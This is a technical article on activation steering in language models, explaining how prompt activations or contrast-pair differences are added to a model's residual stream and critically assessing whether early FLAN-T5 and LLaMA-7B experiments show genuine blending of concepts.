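# Mixing prompts inside a language model: do steering vectors made from prompts combine concepts coherently?

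## How the activations of one prompt are added to another

Activation engineering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. The experimenter doesn't change the model's weights, and usually doesn't change the prompt either. In the simplest version, the experimenter runs the model on a second text, records some of the activations, and adds them to the model's activations as it runs on the original prompt. In 2023, a few small experiments of this kind produced outputs that seemed to blend the ideas of both texts, which made some readers more hopeful about the approach. Whether the ideas combine or only appear in the same sentence depends a good deal on what the experimenter adds and where.

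### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in many of the early experiments, has 1,600 numbers per token. The lists then pass through a series of layers (48 in GPT-2-XL). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's list separately. Each part adds its output to the numbers already in the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

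Every layer contributes by addition, so a vector added from outside at least has the same form as the layers' own contributions. But the resulting activations may not resemble any that occurred during training.

The experiments use two kinds of model. An encoder-decoder model, such as FLAN-T5, has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the whole input, where each token can draw on every other, and the decoder then writes the answer token by token using the encoder's output. A decoder-only model, such as GPT-2 or LLaMA, has one stack for both prompt and answer, and each token draws only on the tokens before it. Adding something in an encoder changes the model's representation of the question before the model has written a word, and the entire decoder can still process the change. In a decoder-only model, the addition goes into the same stream of activations that produces the words, and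 only the layers above it can process the change.

### Adding a mixing prompt

Call the text that the model has to continue the base prompt, and the second text the mixing prompt. The procedure runs as follows. Run the model on the mixing prompt and record the activations at some layer. Run it on the base prompt as far as the same layer. Multiply the recorded activations by a number, the coefficient, and add them in. Then let the remaining layers finish as usual. As a formula:

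h′ = h + c · h(mix)

Here h is the base prompt's activation, h(mix) is the mixing prompt's activation at the same layer, c is the coefficient, and h′ is what the next layer receives. *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*, a write-up from a summer 2023 research programme, applies this method by adding activations once, after one encoder block, with coefficients from 0.1 to 100.

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a toy model whose residual stream holds one number per position instead of 1,600. Suppose the base prompt is "I love dogs". The model puts a start marker in front, so there are four positions, and just before layer 6 the three words hold 20, 35 and 5. The mixing prompt, "wedding", has two positions. At the same layer, its start marker holds −10 and "wedding" holds 36. The prompts are aligned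 at their first positions, and the mixing prompt's numbers are multiplied by a coefficient and added to the base prompt's. With a coefficient of 1, the base prompt's start marker drops by 10 and "I" goes from 20 to 56. With a coefficient of 2, the additions would be −20 and 72. The numbers for "love" and "dogs" have not changed yet, but from the next attention step onwards the altered number for "I" affects both.

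This procedure adds the mixing prompt's whole activation, not only the part that represents the idea of a wedding. That activation holds whatever the model has computed about the text so far, including its topic, its grammar, its length, and whether it is a question or a list. The added format does little harm when both prompts ask the same kind of question in the same words, because it matches the format already there. Otherwise, the procedure adds information about a second grammar to an activation that already holds the base prompt's own.

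A follow-up, *Activation adding experiments with llama-7b*, switched to a decoder-only model and added only the attention values at one layer, leaving out the rest of the running sum. It still did not subtract any activations.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why numbers from one text would mean anything inside another. A list of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) describes the hypothesis as the idea that many concepts people can recognise correspond to directions in that space. On this view, moving a text's activation along the wedding direction makes the text more wedding-like, whatever it is about. Arithmetic on word vectors and the "smile vectors" of image generators gave researchers earlier reasons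 to try this. The idea is still a hypothesis, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes it as one.

Even if it holds, it would mean only that an activation can contain a dog direction and a wedding direction at once. The later layers might still respond to each direction separately, and not to the pair.

Jorgensen and colleagues use the hypothesis to write an activation as a sum of three parts:

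h = α · f + b + v

The vector f is the direction of the concept, and α is how strongly the text expresses it. The vector b is an offset shared by all of the model's activations, and v is everything else about this particular text. The offset matters because it is large and holds no information about the concept. Adding a mixing prompt with a coefficient of 10 therefore adds the wedding component, the offset and v, each multiplied by 10.

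### Adding the difference of a contrast pair

Turner and colleagues take two prompts, one with the property they want and one with its opposite or with nothing in particular, and subtract:

h′ = h + c · (h(+) − h(−))

The vector in brackets is a steering vector, and the two prompts are a contrast pair. The standard example is "Love" and "Hate". GPT-2 stores "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into two, so the procedure pads the shorter prompt until the lengths match and then subtracts the activations position by position. The steering vector is therefore a row of vectors, one for each position. In a decoder-only model, the start marker's vector is exactly zero, because activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, and both prompts begin with the same marker.

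In the three-part sum, subtraction removes the offset b and anything else the two prompts share. This leaves the difference in the concept plus the difference in the leftovers.

The vector's meaning therefore depends on the negative prompt. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" should cancel what the words share, such as being short, emotional and strong, and keep the difference in sentiment. Subtracting a blank space instead keeps the shared properties as well. Weddings have no natural opposite, so Turner and colleagues subtract a space from "weddings" in one of their main experiments.

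Subtraction also changes what an experiment can show about combining ideas. A contrast pair adds one property, more or less isolated from its context, to the base prompt, whereas a mixing prompt adds a whole second text. If a "Love" minus "Hate" vector makes a sentence about dogs more affectionate, that is evidence that a model can apply an added property to a topic, but only weak evidence that two full prompts would blend.

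### Averaging over many pairs

One pair leaves a lot of accident in the vector. "Hate" differs from "Love" in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the phrases each word usually appears in. The obvious remedy is to average over many pairs:

h′ = h + c · (1/n) · Σ [h(+) − h(−)]

with the sum running over all n pairs. If the leftovers are independent from pair to pair and centred on zero, a hundred pairs shrink them to about a tenth of their size in a single pair, while the shared concept survives at full strength. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) gives the formulas for one pair and for many side by side; the single pair is just the case n = 1. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes the difference of means as the most widely used way to get a steering vector.

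Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activation at that letter and averaged the differences over hundreds of questions, which gave them one vector instead of a row of them. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, a software toolkit for steering, write that datasets usually contain 100 to 500 sentences. By default, Dialz uses the direction along which the differences are largest overall (the first principal component) instead of the average.

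The negative set can be neutral text instead of an opposite. Jorgensen and colleagues average the activations of fantasy stories, for example, and subtract the average over ordinary training text, which stands in for b. *Steering Awareness* (2025) takes the activation of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept and subtracts the mean activation over 152 neutral words.

Averaging removes only the features that vary between examples, so an irrelevant feature shared by every positive example stays in the vector along with the concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions in which the letter C always stood for "expected", then reassigned the letters at test time. On their main dataset, the vectors followed the old letter more than the old meaning, but on a dataset of social judgements they followed the meaning more.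 A name like "the sycophancy vector" therefore describes how someone made the vector, and its contents still need checking.

### Layer, position and coefficient

All three procedures leave the same choices open, and theory gives little guidance on them.

In the early layers, activations still resemble the individual words, and near the end few layers remain to make use of an addition. Turner and colleagues found the middle layers most effective, and *Steering Awareness* uses a point about two-thirds of the way through the model. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and kept the best. Siddique and colleagues steered ten consecutive layers of Mistral 7B at once. The model can relate the two texts' ideas to each other only after the addition, so an addition at the very end of a decoder-only model can hardly do more than favour certain words. In an encoder-decoder model, the whole decoder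 still follows an addition made after the last encoder block.

The experimenter chooses which position to read a vector from and which position to add it to, and the two can differ. Turner and colleagues align their vectors with the start of the base prompt. In the toy example, aligning "wedding" with the end instead would change "love" from 35 to 25 and "dogs" from 5 to 41. Jorgensen and colleagues add their vector only at the final token, where it acts directly on the next word. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the user's prompt, so it keeps affecting the text for as long as the model writes.

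The coefficient scales the added vector, but its values do not carry over from one paper to another. Turner and colleagues typically stay below 15, Gao and colleagues use 0.8, and Jorgensen and colleagues use 60 in one experiment on GPT-2 Small. The effect of a given coefficient depends on the vector's original length, which *Steering Awareness* deliberately leaves unchanged. It also depends on the activation the vector is added to. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so the vector's length matters relative to the activation's. If the two are about equally long, a coefficient of 1 mixes them evenly, and a coefficient of 10 reduces the base prompt to roughly one part in eleven.

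A negative coefficient makes sense for a contrast pair, where it swaps the two prompts, but its meaning is less clear for a mixing prompt. The llama-7b write-up uses −10 in places, which removes the second text's grammar and the shared offset as well as the second text's topic.

Because there are so many settings, experimenters search for good ones by looking at the output. An example found this way shows that a good blend is possible at some setting, but not how often one occurs.

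### Four things a mixture can turn out to be

Go back to "I love dogs" and the mixing prompt "wedding". Here are four continuations, all invented:

- Replacement: "I love dogs. The bride wore her grandmother's dress and the band played until two."
- Juxtaposition: "I love dogs, and the wedding is in June."
- A bland average: "I love dogs. Nothing beats a happy day with the ones you love."
- Integration: "I love dogs, so ours is going to carry the rings down the aisle."

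In replacement, the continuation contains the content of only one of the two texts. Either text can be the one that is lost, so a continuation about two spaniels with no trace of a wedding also counts. Large and tiny coefficients make replacement likely because one text's activations then dominate the sum.

In juxtaposition, both topics appear but neither affects the other, so each half of the sentence would make sense on its own. The added vector can produce this just by making wedding words more probable, and a list of wedding words could do that just as well.

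A bland average is the result people are most likely to mistake for a coherent combination. If the text is vague enough to fit either dogs or weddings, a reader who knows both prompts will find both in it. A fair test would be to show the text to someone who hasn't seen the mixing prompt and ask them to guess it.

Integration is the only one of the four outcomes that needs a combined concept to explain it. A dog carrying rings follows from neither prompt alone, so the model has to use both pieces of information together to produce it.

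Even then, one such sentence is weak evidence. Dogs do carry rings at weddings, and the unsteered model might occasionally write the same line, so the experimenter has to count how often it does. Also, once a steered model has written the word "wedding", it continues from that word as it would from any prompt. The added activations may have contributed only that word, and ordinary text prediction the rest. An output that connects the two topics before naming either would be better evidence than one that mentions a wedding and then makes sense of it.

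A reader commenting on the FLAN-T5 write-up asked nearly this question, namely how to measure whether concepts are mixed correctly rather than placed side by side and unrelated. The experimenter replied that the mixing seemed correct "in some subjective sense" and suggested that a more advanced model such as GPT-4 could score it.

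## The first examples of mixed prompts, in FLAN-T5 and LLaMA-7B

The experimenter judged about a dozen pairs of prompts by eye on two small FLAN-T5 models and called the mixing correct "in some subjective sense". A follow-up on LLaMA-7B added a few more pairs. Earlier work on GPT-2-XL had inspired both experiments. Much of the later research uses differences between prompts, as Panickssery and colleagues do with their averaged pairs, so these outputs are still the most direct evidence of the effect of mixing in a whole second prompt.

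### Two models with one task each

In *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*, the experimenter fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small (80 million parameters, eight encoder blocks) to list the ingredients of a dish, and FLAN-T5-base (250 million parameters, twelve encoder blocks) to describe how someone would feel in a situation. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training examples for both. In one example for FLAN-T5-base, someone loses track of time at a pottery wheel, and the target answer is relaxation and contentment.

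The experimenter fine-tuned the models because small models get many questions wrong, and wrong answers would have made the mixtures hard to interpret. Recipes and feelings seemed good tasks because people can easily recognise a hybrid dish or a mixed emotion.

Both choices also make it easier to get something that looks like a blend, so fluent output is weak evidence here. All the questions within a task begin with the same words, so the two formats match. A model that has just practised short descriptions of feelings will probably write another one even if its activations are somewhat scrambled. People do have mixed feelings, so "pain and pride" sounds coherent even if the model took one word from each side.

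Additions in FLAN-T5's decoder worked much less well and often led to grammatical errors. The experimenter guessed that an addition this late leaves the decoder with a confusing representation of the question.

### A poetry prize and a broken leg

The main example mixes "Winning a poetry competition" with "Breaking a leg". On its own, the first situation gets the answer that the person would feel elated and proud because their talent and hard work paid off. The second gets pain, shock and a sense of loss. The experimenter added the broken-leg activations once, after block 9 of 12, at four strengths:

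- At 0.1, the answer is word for word the one for the poetry competition.
- At 1, it is pain, surprise and "a sense of triumph for overcoming a challenging physical and mental challenge".
- At 1.5, the person feels "devastated, upset, and a bit scared".
- At 10, they feel pain, shock and "determination to get back to the proper care".

The output at 1 is the best candidate for integration in either set of experiments. It mentions overcoming a challenge, which neither separate answer does. The challenge is both physical and mental, which fits a broken leg and a poetry competition rather well.

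But the order of the words matters, because the model writes "pain", "surprise" and "triumph" before it gives a reason. Once it has written both "pain" and "triumph", overcoming a challenge is the obvious way to connect them. An easy check is to give the model only the poetry question, with nothing added, and make its answer start with "Feelings of pain, surprise, and a sense of triumph for". If it continues with a physical and mental challenge, the broken leg contributed only a couple of feeling words.

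The other three strengths are easier to classify. At 0.1 the poetry competition completely replaces the leg, and at 1.5 the reverse happens. At 10 the leg also mostly replaces the competition, although "determination" sounds like a leftover from the happier situation. That would be odd, since nothing happy appeared at 1.5.

### The other pairs at equal strength

The table in *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5* has twelve entries, each including an output at a coefficient of 1. The entries are sorted into the four outcomes below, though some of the readings are debatable.

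| Base prompt + mixing prompt | Added after | Output at coefficient 1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a poetry competition + breaking a leg | 9 of 12 | Pain, surprise, triumph at overcoming a challenge | Possible integration |
| Winning a chess tournament + breaking an arm | 11 of 12 | "disappointment, pride, and a sense of loss" | Juxtaposition |
| Creating a painting + tripping while jogging | 11 of 12 | Accomplishment and satisfaction | Replacement: no trip |
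| Creating a painting + falling off a horse | 11 of 12 | Satisfaction and "joy in capturing the moment" | Replacement: no fall |
| Winning a poetry competition + perfecting an eclair recipe | 11 of 12 | Elated, proud and satisfied | Bland average |
| Climbing Everest + falling while trampolining | 11 of 12 | Fear, excitement and accomplishment | Juxtaposition |
| Learning clowning + playing in a chess club | 11 of 12 | "the joy of playing in a group" | Bland average |
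| Learning clowning + winning a chess tournament | 11 of 12 | Pride and joy at "achieving a goal in the sport" | Mostly replacement: no clowning |
| Tacos + chicken pie | 4 of 8 | A taco list with chicken | Possible integration |
| Tacos + chicken pie | 8 of 8 | The same, with cumin, paprika and oil | Possible integration |
| Spinach pasta + beef burritos | 8 of 8 | Ground beef, tomato sauce, guacamole | Mostly replacement: no pasta or spinach |
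| Ham sandwich + cheese sandwich | 8 of 8 | Bread, salad, condiments | Bland average |

So three of the twelve might be integration, and two of those three are the same pair of dishes.

In the taco example, the separate answers are a vegetarian taco (tortillas, lettuce, tomatoes, cheese, salsa, sour cream) and a pie with chicken, flour and butter. After block 8, the mixture is "chicken, tortillas, lettuce, tomato, onion, garlic, tomato, cumin, paprika, salt, pepper, vegetable oil", which is a sensible chicken taco. It omits the flour and butter, which don't suit a taco, and includes cumin, which is in neither list.

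However, the pasta and burrito pair at a coefficient of 10 produces ground beef followed by tortillas, lettuce, tomato, onion, garlic, tomato, cumin, paprika, salt and pepper. These last ten items also appear in the taco mixture in the same order, including the repeated tomato, even though the pasta and burrito pair contains no chicken or pie. The model apparently has a stock list for Mexican food with meat. In the taco mixture, the pie probably contributed little besides the chicken, and the cumin probably came from the stock list. Choosing that list still requires both "Mexican" and "meat", so the model combines the concepts to some extent, but much less than it would to work out a hybrid dish.

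The two sandwiches are the cleanest test in the table because the questions differ by one word. A coherent combination would be a ham and cheese sandwich. The model instead lists bread, lettuce, tomato, mayonnaise, mustard, salt and pepper. These are exactly the ingredients that the two separate lists have in common, so the addition kept what the prompts shared and lost both the ham and the cheese.

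### Adding early and adding late

In the comments, the experimenter wrote that additions at later blocks combined concepts better, while earlier additions were more likely to create "strange juxtapositions", such as "Baking a really delicious banana cake" mixed with an injury on a hike.

With a coefficient of 1.5 after block 1, the answer describes pain, disappointment and more disappointment "due to the unexpected injury". The same coefficient after block 12 gives pain, surprise and "a sense of accomplishment for overcoming the mistake". With a coefficient of 10, both answers describe only negative feelings: pain, annoyance and self-doubt after block 1, and pain, shock and a sense of loss after block 12.

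The late version at 1.5 contains something from both sides, although it isn't clear whether the mistake was a burnt cake, a wrong turn on the trail, or something else. It might be an attempt at integration, or it might be the "overcoming" phrase from the broken-leg example again, attached to whatever noun came next. In the early version, the cake has disappeared, so it is a replacement rather than a strange juxtaposition.

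Early additions may do worse because they combine the representations of "cake" and "hiking" before the encoder has formed a full representation of either situation. But the evidence is only one pair of prompts compared at two blocks, and the taco example worked about equally well after block 4 and block 8.

### The coefficients as angles

The four coefficients are unevenly spread between weak and strong, though they look even. If the two activations have the same length and are perpendicular, the sum h + c · h(mix) makes an angle of arctan(c) with the base prompt's activation.

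| Coefficient | Angle from the base prompt | Angle left to the mixing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 84.3° |
| 1 | 45° | 45° |
| 1.5 | 56.3° | 33.7° |
| 10 | 84.3° | 5.7° |
| 100 | 89.4° | 0.6° |

Only mixing coefficients of 1 and 1.5 produce real mixtures. At 0.1 the activation is nearly the same as the base prompt's, and at 10 it is nearly the same as the mixing prompt's.

The real activations are almost certainly not perpendicular, because both questions begin with the same words, but this makes little difference. If they start 60 degrees apart, the first four coefficients turn the sum by about 5, 30, 37 and 55 degrees, which are almost the same fractions of the full angle as in the perpendicular case. Unequal lengths matter more, because if the mixing activation were twice as long as the other, a coefficient of 1 would act like a coefficient of 2.

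An angle is only the right measure if the model ignores length, and T5 mostly does. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, describe a simplified layer normalisation, which rescales the input of every attention and feed-forward part and adds no bias. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) lists T5 and LLaMA among the models that use this kind of rescaling, known as RMSNorm. It divides an activation by its root-mean-square size, so doubling the activation makes no difference to the result. Since

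h + 10 · h(mix) = 10 · (h(mix) + 0.1 · h),

the next block receives exactly the input it would have received if the experimenter had started from the broken leg and added a tenth of the poetry competition. A coefficient of 10 is a coefficient of 0.1 with the prompts swapped.

This predicts that 10 will reproduce the mixing prompt's answer about as reliably as 0.1 reproduces the base prompt's, but it is less reliable. At 0.1, ten of the twelve outputs match the base answer word for word, while at 10 only three match the mixing answer. The rest are mostly close paraphrases, such as one with "pain" in place of "disappointment" after the trampoline fall.

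Part of the gap probably comes from the residual stream. T5 applies normalisation outside the residual path, so each block processes a rescaled copy of the vector and then adds its output to the original, which is still ten times too long. Blocks 10 to 12 therefore add outputs of the usual size to a vector ten times the usual size, which gives them about a tenth of their normal relative weight. The decoder receives something close to the block 9 representation of a broken leg.

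That could explain the stray "determination" without the poetry competition. One way to test this is to run "Breaking a leg" on its own and multiply its activations by 10 after block 9. If the determination still appears, the poetry competition did not cause it.

The leftover angle also seems to matter. When the experimenter mixed clowning with a chess victory, a coefficient of 10 nearly reproduced the chess answer, and 100 reproduced it exactly. Prompts of unequal length could have a similar effect, because positions beyond the end of the shorter prompt may receive nothing, whatever the coefficient.

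Geometry doesn't fully explain the poetry series. Between coefficients of 1 and 1.5, the sum turns by only 11 degrees, but the answer goes from triumph to devastation. One different word near the start can change the rest of a sentence, so a small turn can produce a large change in the text. One output per coefficient is therefore weak evidence of what the model would usually write at that angle.

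### LLaMA-7B and the attention values

The experimenter first tried LLaMA-7B in reply to a reader who pointed out that GPT-style models have no encoder. Without mixing, the model completed "People who break their legs generally feel" with pain in the lower leg, and the same sentence about lottery winners with being blessed by God. Adding lottery activations at block 12 of 32 changed the broken-leg completion to feeling "better after a few days". Taking the activations from a different token changed it to feeling better when walking on crutches. Both completions are more cheerful than the original, but neither mentions luck or money or otherwise suggests the lottery.

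These additions, and those in the follow-up write-up, change only the attention values. An attention head gives each token position a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The match between one position's query and the other positions' keys determines a set of weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. With a multiplier c, the modified version is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)(V + c · V_mix),

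where Q, K and V hold the base prompt's queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and V_mix holds the values from the mixing prompt. Write A for the weights and this becomes A·V + c·A·V_mix.

The attention weights come entirely from the base prompt. If the head gives the base prompt's third position a weight of 0.4, the value from the mixing prompt's third position enters at 0.4c, whichever word is there. The mixing prompt contributes content at this layer, but its own pattern of which word relates to which is lost. That hardly matters for a list like "Baguettes, Cheese, Croissants", but it could matter a lot for a sentence whose meaning depends on who does what to whom.

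Adding values also leaves the rest of the residual stream alone, which helps explain how the base sentence survives multipliers of 10 and 17. Suppose the added part, at a multiplier of 1, is a twentieth as long as the running sum and perpendicular to it. A multiplier of 10 then turns the sum by 27 degrees, compared with 84 degrees if the added part had started out as long as the sum. The one-twentieth is made up, but any small fraction would reduce the turn. The experimenter found that adding only the values gave more intelligible results than the other method in almost all cases.

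The clearest comparison uses the base prompt "My favourite food is", with values added at layer 20 of 32 and a multiplier of 10. The model answers with a veggie burger when the mixing prompt is about being vegan and liking animals and nature, and with "a good old fashioned burger" when it is about being a carnivore who loves meat. Only the mixing prompt differs between the two runs, so each acts as a control for the other. A veggie burger is also a proper answer to the base prompt, so the model has used the vegan text to complete the sentence appropriately. However, a modest boost to the word "veggie" would give the same result.

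The strangest output comes from adding "Baguettes, Cheese, Croissants" to "The capital of Germany is", at layer 25 with a multiplier of 17. LLaMA continues: "Paris, but the capital of France is Paris." The mixing prompt never mentions France or Paris, so the model must have linked the food to the country or the city. If we read the base prompt as a relation (capital of) and a subject (Germany), the addition kept the relation and replaced the subject, producing a false sentence. The experimenter lists this among the concepts "mixed in a logical manner". One can see where Paris came from, but the false answer looks more like a warning about using this method to control a model.

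Negative multipliers produced one good pair of outputs. The base prompt is "When I meet friends I generally", and the mixing prompt is "I am helpful, harmless and honest". At a multiplier of 10, the speaker wants to know how the friends are doing and what they are up to. At −10, the speaker doesn't ask, and isn't interested in "their jobs, their marriages, their children". Something about concern for other people seems to have carried over with the right sign. Honesty and harmlessness don't appear in either output.

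The same trick worked less well on "My favorite characters in movies are usually". Adding "I am an evil deceptive AI" gave villains, but subtracting it gave characters who are "a little off" and quirky, which isn't much of an opposite. The follow-up doesn't show an unmixed continuation for any of its examples, so a reader can't tell how much mixing changed each output, and LLaMA's continuation with the question about friends might well have appeared without it.

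The experimenter first searched for settings by trial and error, then automated the search by running the addition over all the attention heads with different scaling factors. Late layers with high multipliers worked best, while early layers had no visible effect or produced nonsense. This resembles the FLAN-T5 result, but LLaMA has no separate decoder that runs afterwards. Only seven layers remain between layer 25 and the next word, so this result is roughly what one would expect if the addition mainly makes certain words more likely.

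### How much a good example is worth

One reader of the FLAN-T5 results had not expected "a non-superficial combination of concepts" and became more optimistic about activation engineering. The experimenter's example of a correct mixture was victory and injury combining into the idea of overcoming adversity, but he or she cautioned that tests on larger models would show how well this holds up with more complex combinations.

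In 2023, it wasn't obvious that adding two whole prompts together would produce anything but noise. The outputs show that a model can keep working with such a sum, but most of the table doesn't show that the concepts combine.

The selection of examples is a problem for the stronger claim. The experimenter gives no rule for choosing the pairs. The FLAN-T5 table does include failures, such as the sandwiches, but the LLaMA examples come from a search over layers and multipliers, and the multiplier of 17 was probably not the first one tried. Suppose, for illustration, that such a search tries 160 settings for a pair of prompts, and each setting independently has a 2% chance of producing a clever-looking sentence by accident. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 96%. Real outputs at neighbouring settings wouldn't be independent, but a search of this kind can still find good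 examples when there is no real effect.

Nobody scored the outputs blind, either. There are no runs with an unrelated mixing prompt, which would show how often the model writes about overcoming challenges after any disturbance, and no comparison with asking the model about both situations in one question. If FLAN-T5 answers "winning a poetry competition with a broken leg" no better than it answers the sum, then the sum works as well as could be expected.

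### Later experiments that come close

No one seems to have directly replicated either set of experiments. The closest experiment with a proper score is in Ramesh and Li (2025), *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*. They give one copy of a LLaMA model a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and ask a second copy which country Alice is in. The second copy receives only the first copy's last-token activation after layer 26, which the researchers add to the second copy's own activation, average with it, or use to replace it. The test has 100 such questions, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the right country. In another 70 questions, the second copy has to pick an investment using a tip that only the first copy has read.

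| Accuracy (%) | Countries, 3B model | Countries, 8B model | Investments, 3B model | Investments, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 0 | 2 | 38.6 | 54.3 |
| Sum | 34 | 71 | 50.0 | 85.7 |
| Average | 36 | 70 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| Overwriting | 78 | 83 | 90.0 | 95.7 |
| Both prompts as one text | 84 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

The sum works some of the time. The rise from 2% to 71% can't come from reading the outputs generously, because each answer is either right or wrong and the second copy lacks the information to produce it alone. But overwriting scores higher than adding in every column, and putting both prompts into one text scores highest. Ramesh and Li suggest that sums and averages probably fall outside the activations the model normally produces, and that the second copy loses little when they overwrite its last token because the earlier tokens still hold the question. If so, two prompts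 combine better at separate positions, where attention can bring them together, than at a single position.

The sum is twice the average, so both point in the same direction. On the country questions they score nearly the same, as expected from the angle argument. On the investment questions the smaller model gets 50% with the sum and 80% with the average, so the vector's length matters there, presumably because later layers have less effect on a longer running sum.

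A country lookup isn't a blend of two ideas, though. The activation from the Athens sentence may already contain Greece, so that the question only has to pick it out. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses a stricter design on Llama 2 7B, with pairs of translation prompts that differ in both the word to translate and the output language. The experimenters overwrite the last token's activation in one prompt with the activation from the other, layer by layer, and measure the probability of all four combinations of word and language. These include one prompt's word in the other prompt's language. Neither prompt alone asks for that crossed answer, so it clearly counts as a combination. The same scoring would work for summed activations.

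### A control for the broken leg

An experimenter could settle the poetry and broken-leg example in an afternoon with a model of this size. They would fix block 9 and a coefficient of 1 in advance, then collect perhaps 200 answers in each of five conditions. The model would have to sample its words with some randomness, or it would give the same answer every time.

1. The original mixture of the two situations.
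2. The poetry competition mixed with other situations from the same task, such as waiting for a bus, and with random vectors of the same length as the broken-leg activations.
3. The poetry competition with no addition, but with a higher probability for the words that the model uses about a broken leg.
4. Two separate runs, one per situation, with the next-word probabilities averaged at every step. Both runs continue the same growing answer.
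5. One ordinary question that names both situations.

The fourth condition matters most because it mixes the two prompts only at the level of words, after each run has finished its own computation. If it produces text about triumph over a physical and mental challenge just as often, there is no reason to think the concepts combined inside the model.

Scorers who don't know which condition an answer came from would first try to pick the two situations out of a list of ten. This would catch the bland averages. Next they would judge whether the answer combines the situations or only mentions both. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives a usable definition, written for a task in which a language model has to fuse two concepts. In a real blend, both concepts shape the same property. A cyborg qualifies because its self-regulation combines an organism's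 homeostasis with a machine's feedback. The definition rules out listing one property from each concept or using one concept only as an adjective for the other. The veggie burger fails by that standard. The "physical and mental challenge" might pass, if the physical part comes from the leg and the mental part from the poetry.

Suppose the scorers find a real blend in 30% of the original mixtures and in 15% of the word-level ones. With 200 answers each, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a 15-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the two rates were about equal, the famous sentence would be a product of averaging words. The question that names both situations gives a rough ceiling for these rates, because a model with 250 million parameters, trained on one situation at a time, may not produce a real blend even when asked for one in plain English.

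## Controlled tests of single contrast pairs

The GPT-2-XL experiments that inspired the FLAN-T5 and LLaMA-7B write-ups did include controls. Turner and colleagues, who call their contrast-pair method Activation Addition, compared it with adding random vectors, using vectors from other layers, and writing the word into the prompt. Most of these comparisons test a sceptical explanation, called token injection, that the addition only makes the model behave as if the prompt contained an extra word. If so, the outputs show how GPT-2-XL handles an odd prompt and are poor evidence that concepts can be added together.

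Turner and colleagues selected their examples, though less heavily than in the LLaMA-7B search. They fixed their sampling settings in advance, generated three completions per example and printed the most compelling one. They also tried various contrast pairs until some worked, and dropped one of twelve because its first three completions were unimpressive.

### "Love" with and without "Hate"

GPT-2-XL normally continues "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added before layer 6 at a coefficient of 5, it continues with "you're a wonderful person". Another run produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", but the researchers picked that one from thirty attempts.

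Steering with "Love" failed when "Hate" was not subtracted. When Turner and colleagues subtracted only a blank, the model's continuation was "you're a jerk. You are the worst person I've ever met". They suggest that the negative prompt helps to specify the direction, which is plausible, since the activation for "Love" also contains the large offset shared by all activations. But this run also changed the layer to 10 and the coefficient to 3, so the failure can't be attributed to the missing "Hate" alone. They also tried "Love" with nothing subtracted at layer 6, which failed too, but that run used a coefficient of 10, so it also differs from the successful run in more than the missing "Hate".

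The failure matters for mixing prompts because adding the activations for "Love" alone is the same operation as the FLAN-T5 experiment, which added the activations for a question about a broken leg to those for a question about a poetry competition. The two FLAN-T5 questions had the same format, though, while here one text is a single word and the other is half a sentence.

The successful example is flawed too, because the vector is added at the positions of "I" and "hate" in the base prompt. If the vector is about as long as the activation it joins, a coefficient of 5 means the original activation for "hate" makes up only roughly a sixth of the total at that position. The continuation may be loving partly because the addition drowned out the one hateful word in the prompt. The addition can't have removed the word's influence completely, since the activations at "you" and "because" already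 contained information from it after six layers. A prompt such as "After all these years I hate you because" would be a fairer test, because the vector would be added at "After" and "all" instead.

### A random vector of the same length

Turner and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance would make GPT-2-XL's output emotional. They drew a random vector, scaled it to the length of "Anger" minus "Calm" at each position, and added it in the same way. The model then continued "I think you're" with "right. I'm just not sure how to make it work", which is almost the same as the unsteered text. A disturbance of this size evidently does not make the output angry by itself.

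Turner and colleagues also measured how much each vector changed the next-word probabilities over dozens of prompts, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The random vector changed them more than the anger vector did, which they take as a sign that the anger vector is more targeted. Presumably the random vector slightly shifts the probabilities of many words without changing which words make sense.

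The random vector in the printed example was as long as the anger vector at a coefficient of 1, but the angry completions used a coefficient of 10. At ten times that length, the random vector noticeably changed the text (GPT-2-XL began to refer to Shrek with female pronouns), but the text stayed about as coherent as before.

A random direction is also a weak control, because real text may never produce one. The test closest to a stronger control used the vector for "fdsajl; fs" minus spaces. At a coefficient of 1,000, it made GPT-2-XL write keyboard-mashing nonsense, similar to the random typing the vector came from.

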